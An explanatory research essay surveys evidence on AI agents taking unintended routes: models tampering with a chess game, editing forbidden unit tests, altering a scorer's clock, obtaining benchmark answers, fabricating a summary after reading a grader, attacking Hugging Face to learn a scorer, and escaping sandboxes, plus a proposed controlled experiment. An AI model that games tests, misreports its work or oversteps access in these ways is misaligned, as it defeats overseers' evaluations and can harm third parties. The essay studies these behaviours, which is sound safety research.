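In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do this. They say the skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and that the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen security benchmarks to check the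 claim independently and also concluded that the model was a major advance in exploiting known flaws.

Anthropic's statement fits the first step of the argument against richer models, that a world model doesn't label facts by purpose. But Anthropic also credits better reasoning and autonomy, which are closer to better search, and it did not describe an experiment that separated their effects from those of knowledge. The statement is good evidence that ordinary training can supply the means for a harmful plan. However, because people had asked the model to look for flaws, it doesn't show whether an agent would use those means without being asked.

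### Winning without playing better chess

In a 2025 study by Palisade Research, reasoning models had to beat a strong chess engine, and some tampered with the game instead of outplaying the engine. An earlier Arbital list of ways to win a chess game away from the board included this kind of plan. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes the study as a single toy setting. The models also had almost no chance of winning honestly, so the result is weak evidence about how agents behave on tasks they can complete in the intended way.

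In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported similar behaviour, mostly by OpenAI's o3, in realistic software tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes one case in which a model interfered with the clock that the scoring program used. Omohundro's imaginary chess robot does much the same to its win counter.

By June 2026, such behaviour was common enough to spoil one of METR's main measurements. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model scores better by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR (2026) had tested with the same software.

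| How METR treats the detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, so every attempt on those tasks must have involved detected cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

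Agents have also used what they know about AI research. According to The Decoder, when Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of hard web searches, the model identified the benchmark and obtained the answers in 2 of 1,266 tasks. It had first searched the web at great length without success.

The best-known incident outside a test environment is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's August 2026 report found that OpenAI agents taking a security evaluation attacked the company, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

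### Tests that a correct program must fail

A shortcut can be hard to tell from an unusual but honest solution. Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by making the honest solution fail. They took existing programming benchmarks and altered the unit tests, which compare a program's output with the expected result. For example, if the written task asks for a function that doubles a number, a test might require it to turn 2 into 5. The instructions said to follow the written task, so any program that passed the tests must have violated the task.

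The researchers altered the tests either by changing one expected result or by adding a test that contradicted an existing one. When they changed one expected result, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks that involved repairing a large piece of real software, but on only 2.9% of the short programming puzzles. When they added a contradictory test, it cheated on 54% of the repair tasks.

The models cheated in different ways, even when they cheated at similar rates. When Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated on repair tasks with contradictory tests, they changed the tests more than 79% of the time, although the instructions forbade it. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including standard features of the programming language that made wrong results count as right. All these models have probably seen those features many times in training, so the difference seems to come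 more from habit than from knowledge, as Turner's account would predict.

Letting agents submit several times, with feedback on failed tests, helped them find both legitimate solutions and ways to cheat. The average share of ordinary tasks they solved rose from 80% to 83%, and their average cheating rate on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

### Changing a ticket that can't be changed

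An unintended route can be harmless. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, from November 2025, describes a test in which the model acts as an airline's service agent. A distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move a flight by two days. The airline doesn't allow changes to those tickets, so the designers expected the agent to refuse.

Opus 4.5 read in the airline's policy that every passenger could move to a higher cabin class and that passengers in higher classes could change their flights, so it proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing the flight. The customer would pay more but travel on the right day. Anthropic calls the solution legitimate but adds that clever ways around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other contexts.

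The test scored this as a failure, so the model wasn't exploiting the benchmark's objective. Its plan seems to have served the passenger at the expense of what the airline intended by its policy. In the terms of the courier example, the plan's value V depends on whether the passenger or the airline is judging it.

Anthropic's system card, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, describes a second loophole, in which the model treated cancelling and rebooking as different from changing a booking. The behaviour appeared to come from empathy for people in difficult circumstances. It stopped when the policy included an explicit statement that its purpose was to prevent changes by any route.

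### What the agents had to know

None of these routes needed knowledge that people would normally call dangerous.

| Task | Knowledge the agent used | Ordinary use of that knowledge | Where it probably came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beat the chess engine | A computer game is also data that can be changed | Saving and restoring files | Text about programming |
| Make a program run fast | How programs measure time | Finding slow code | Public code and practice on programming tasks |
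| Pass the impossible tests | How tests decide whether two results match | Writing and repairing tests | Public code and practice on programming tasks |
| Answer hard web questions | AI benchmarks have names, styles and answer keys | Following AI research | Web pages about AI |
| Help the airline customer | Which tickets allow which changes | Serving customers | The policy supplied in the test |

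Only the last source is certain, because the agent's written reasoning quotes the policy. The others are inferences, since nobody traced the knowledge to particular training texts.

The table supports the claim that models can form unintended plans from knowledge they gained for ordinary work. A developer could hardly remove most of that knowledge and still have a useful programming agent. But nearly every capable programming model has it, so it can't easily explain why some models take unintended routes much more often than others.

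### Do more capable agents do it more often?

Before language-model agents were common, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using four reinforcement learning environments with flawed rewards. They varied the agents' capability by changing model size, how finely the agents could control their actions, the noise in their observations, and training time. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. Sometimes the agents' behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of capability, and the true reward fell sharply.

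Reducing the noise is the closest of the four to enriching a world model, because it gives the agent more information about its situation. However, Pan and colleagues trained every agent on the flawed reward, so their result shows what happens when an agent gets better at pursuing a bad objective, and language-model agents have more complicated training.

Newer evidence points in both directions. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examines five sets of agent tasks and finds that violations generally became more common from one model release to the next, at least until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. It reports these rates for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks:

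| Earlier and later model | Tasks with a violation, earlier | Tasks with a violation, later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | 1.49% | 4.48% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 | 1.49% | 2.99% |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.28% | 12.82% |

The Anthropic percentages would fit 1, 2 and 3 tasks out of 67, so one or two tasks could account for those increases. The OpenAI percentages would fit 1 and 10 tasks out of 78, which is harder to attribute to chance. A task counts if any attempt at it involved a violation. The paper treats the trend as descriptive because the rates depend on the opportunities each task offers, and because not every model had the same access to the network and to old versions of the code.

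*SpecBench* (2026) finds the opposite trend on long programming projects. It compares an agent's program's scores on tests the agent can see with its scores on hidden tests. Nearly all the models do well on the visible tests, but weaker models do much worse on the hidden ones. The gap shrinks as models get stronger, though it never reaches zero.

I doubt that these results conflict. A large gap in *SpecBench* may mean that an agent deliberately wrote code to fit the visible tests, or that it programmed badly. Stronger agents can write a working program more often, so they have less need for a shortcut, just as the parcel robot had no reason to set off the alarm once it knew about the loading bay. Impossible tasks have no legitimate solution, and Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more on impossible software repairs. However, the newer Claude models cheated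 less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) shows that a model can complete more tasks than another without exploiting more flaws. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 86.2%, and neither exploited a flaw in any run. GPT-4o completed 79.5% and had an exploit rate of 0.9%. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%. Its developers trained it to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first showing it examples of good answers.

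### Clearer instructions and lower rates

Small changes in the wording of instructions can greatly change how often a model cheats. Zhong and colleagues gave models the contradictory puzzles with four versions of the instructions. The loosest told the model to follow the written task and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so a model that cheated was still doing part of what it was asked. The strictest told it to stop and explain the problem if a test was wrong. With stricter instructions, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1%, and o3's fell from more than 85% to 33%.

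On the harder repair tasks, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate of unintended solutions only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents flag a task for a person and end the attempt helped much more, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

Misunderstanding explains only some of the cheating. GPT-5 still cheated on more than half of the repair tasks after clear instructions not to. Like the genie in Bensinger's story, a model can understand a request without acting on it. Clear instructions are also easier to write when people already know the loophole. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the exploit they were testing for, which lowered the rate of cheating for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. They expect a smaller effect in real use, where nobody can list every exploit beforehand.

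Limiting agents' access to the tests worked best against cheating. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell close to zero, but the agents did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored their performance on ordinary tasks, though some cheating remained.

The newest models sometimes do well even in situations designed to tempt them. O’Rahilly and Kaviani built such scenarios for Anthropic in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), the newest Claude models misused what they found in 0.6% to 1.6% of cases, compared with 12.7% and 25.8% for two earlier versions. Infobae adds that these rates don't estimate how often this happens in real use.

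Low rates of misbehaviour are encouraging, but they have more than one possible explanation. METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. Anthropic gives a more ordinary reason for caution in its research on model failures. If researchers develop a scenario by testing it on some models, another model may fail less often simply because nobody found the version most likely to make it fail.

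### Why comparing generations can't settle it

A new model usually knows more than the one before it, but its developers have also changed what they reward. To see how this confuses the comparison, write the rate of unintended routes as

$$r = k\,u$$

where $k$ is the probability that the agent knows of such a route during a task, and $u$ is the probability that it takes the route if it knows of one. Suppose an old model has $k = 0.2$ and $u = 0.5$, so it takes an unintended route in 10% of tasks. The new model knows of a route four times as often, but its developers have penalized shortcuts in training, so $k = 0.8$ and $u = 0.05$. Its rate is 4%. Someone who saw only the two rates might conclude that added knowledge made the model safer. Without the change in training, the rate would have been 40%.

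GPT-5.6 Sol's violation rate on Terminal-Bench was ten times that of GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been able to find more ways to pass a test, or its training may have rewarded passing tests by any means. It may also have had more opportunities to commit violations, since the researchers did not make the conditions identical for the two models.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues came closer to separating the two by comparing models before and after training. They used eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, an agent has to summarize several articles, but one article's file is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 detected the empty file, read the scoring program, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of the nonexistent article.

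The researchers tested four pairs of models with public weights. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training with reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer can check. The second model exploited flaws more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. A 170% increase would turn a rate of 10% into 27%. Averaged over the models, the increase was about 300% in the programming settings and 43% in the others.

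This is good evidence that training can change how often models take unintended routes without adding much new text to learn from. It supports Turner's emphasis on what training reinforces, but also shows that training can reinforce bad habits as easily as good ones. More than the incentives changed, though. Some of the original models couldn't get far enough in the more complicated settings to exploit anything, so part of the increase comes from greater ability. The trained models also mentioned the relevant facts more often, such as that they could get a high score without seeing the missing article. They may have thought of the route more often, or only written it down more often.

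Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the behaviour in commercial models came from exploits that training had rewarded and how much from the general style of reasoning that training teaches. Reasoning effort during the task mattered less. All six models they tested exploited flaws more often at high effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the rate, and the two Claude models exploited flaws at least as often with no reasoning at all.

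*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests how the same models behave as their knowledge changes. Three models played the word-guessing game Wordle ten times in a row and remembered earlier games. The researchers had left a way to find the hidden answer. The models often played several games before discovering it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

The models' training didn't change during these runs, so it can't explain why a model started to cheat halfway through. The three models seem to have needed only to discover the route. But a model that looks for loopholes is more likely to find one, so it may have discovered the route in the runs where it was most ready to use it. A model might also repeat its earlier behaviour simply because that behaviour is in its memory. Two other models never cheated in this game, and the result doesn't show whether they failed to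 find the answer or found it but didn't use it.

### An experiment that changes only what the agent knows

To isolate the effect of knowledge, researchers would have to control which models know about a route instead of waiting for some models to find it. They could state the fact in the instructions, as in the test with invented delivery rules, but stating a fact just before a task also hints that it is relevant. It would be better to teach the models the fact beforehand, among many other facts.

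Suppose researchers invent a courier firm and write two versions of a long manual for its software. One includes a chapter on how the database records deliveries, which the firm needs for correcting mis-scanned parcels, while the other has an equally long chapter on printing labels instead. The researchers train several copies of the same model on each version, then quiz them to check that only the first group knows how deliveries are recorded. Filtering real training text would also vary what the models know, but it could remove useful skills along with the fact.

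All the copies then do the same delivery work with the same access. The same plans are possible for every copy, including entering a false delivery, but only the first group starts with information about that plan. The researchers would also record whether copies in the second group find it on their own.

To separate knowledge from incentives, the researchers would give half of each group further training on unrelated tasks that rewards only the recorded score. The other half would practise the same tasks, but with a penalty for shortcuts. These invented results show what different explanations would predict for the share of runs with false deliveries:

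| Manual chapter and later training | If knowledge is enough | If training is enough | If it takes both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels, shortcuts penalized | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Database, shortcuts penalized | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| Labels, only the score rewarded | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| Database, only the score rewarded | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The last column shows what to expect if the case against richer models is right. In the "training is enough" column, agents without the database chapter would have to discover the route while working.

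Rare behaviour takes many runs to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in its rate from 1% to 3%, the researchers would need roughly 770 independent runs in each group. They would also need several separately trained copies of the model, because a single copy might behave unusually by chance.

The researchers should also count accidental damage, because copies that know how the database works might enter more false deliveries on purpose but corrupt fewer records by mistake. Supporters of richer models would expect at least the drop in mistakes. The researchers could also repeat the experiment with an explicit instruction never to record a delivery that hasn't happened. If the copies that know about the database then behave like the others, a clear rule is enough to make the knowledge harmless in this task.
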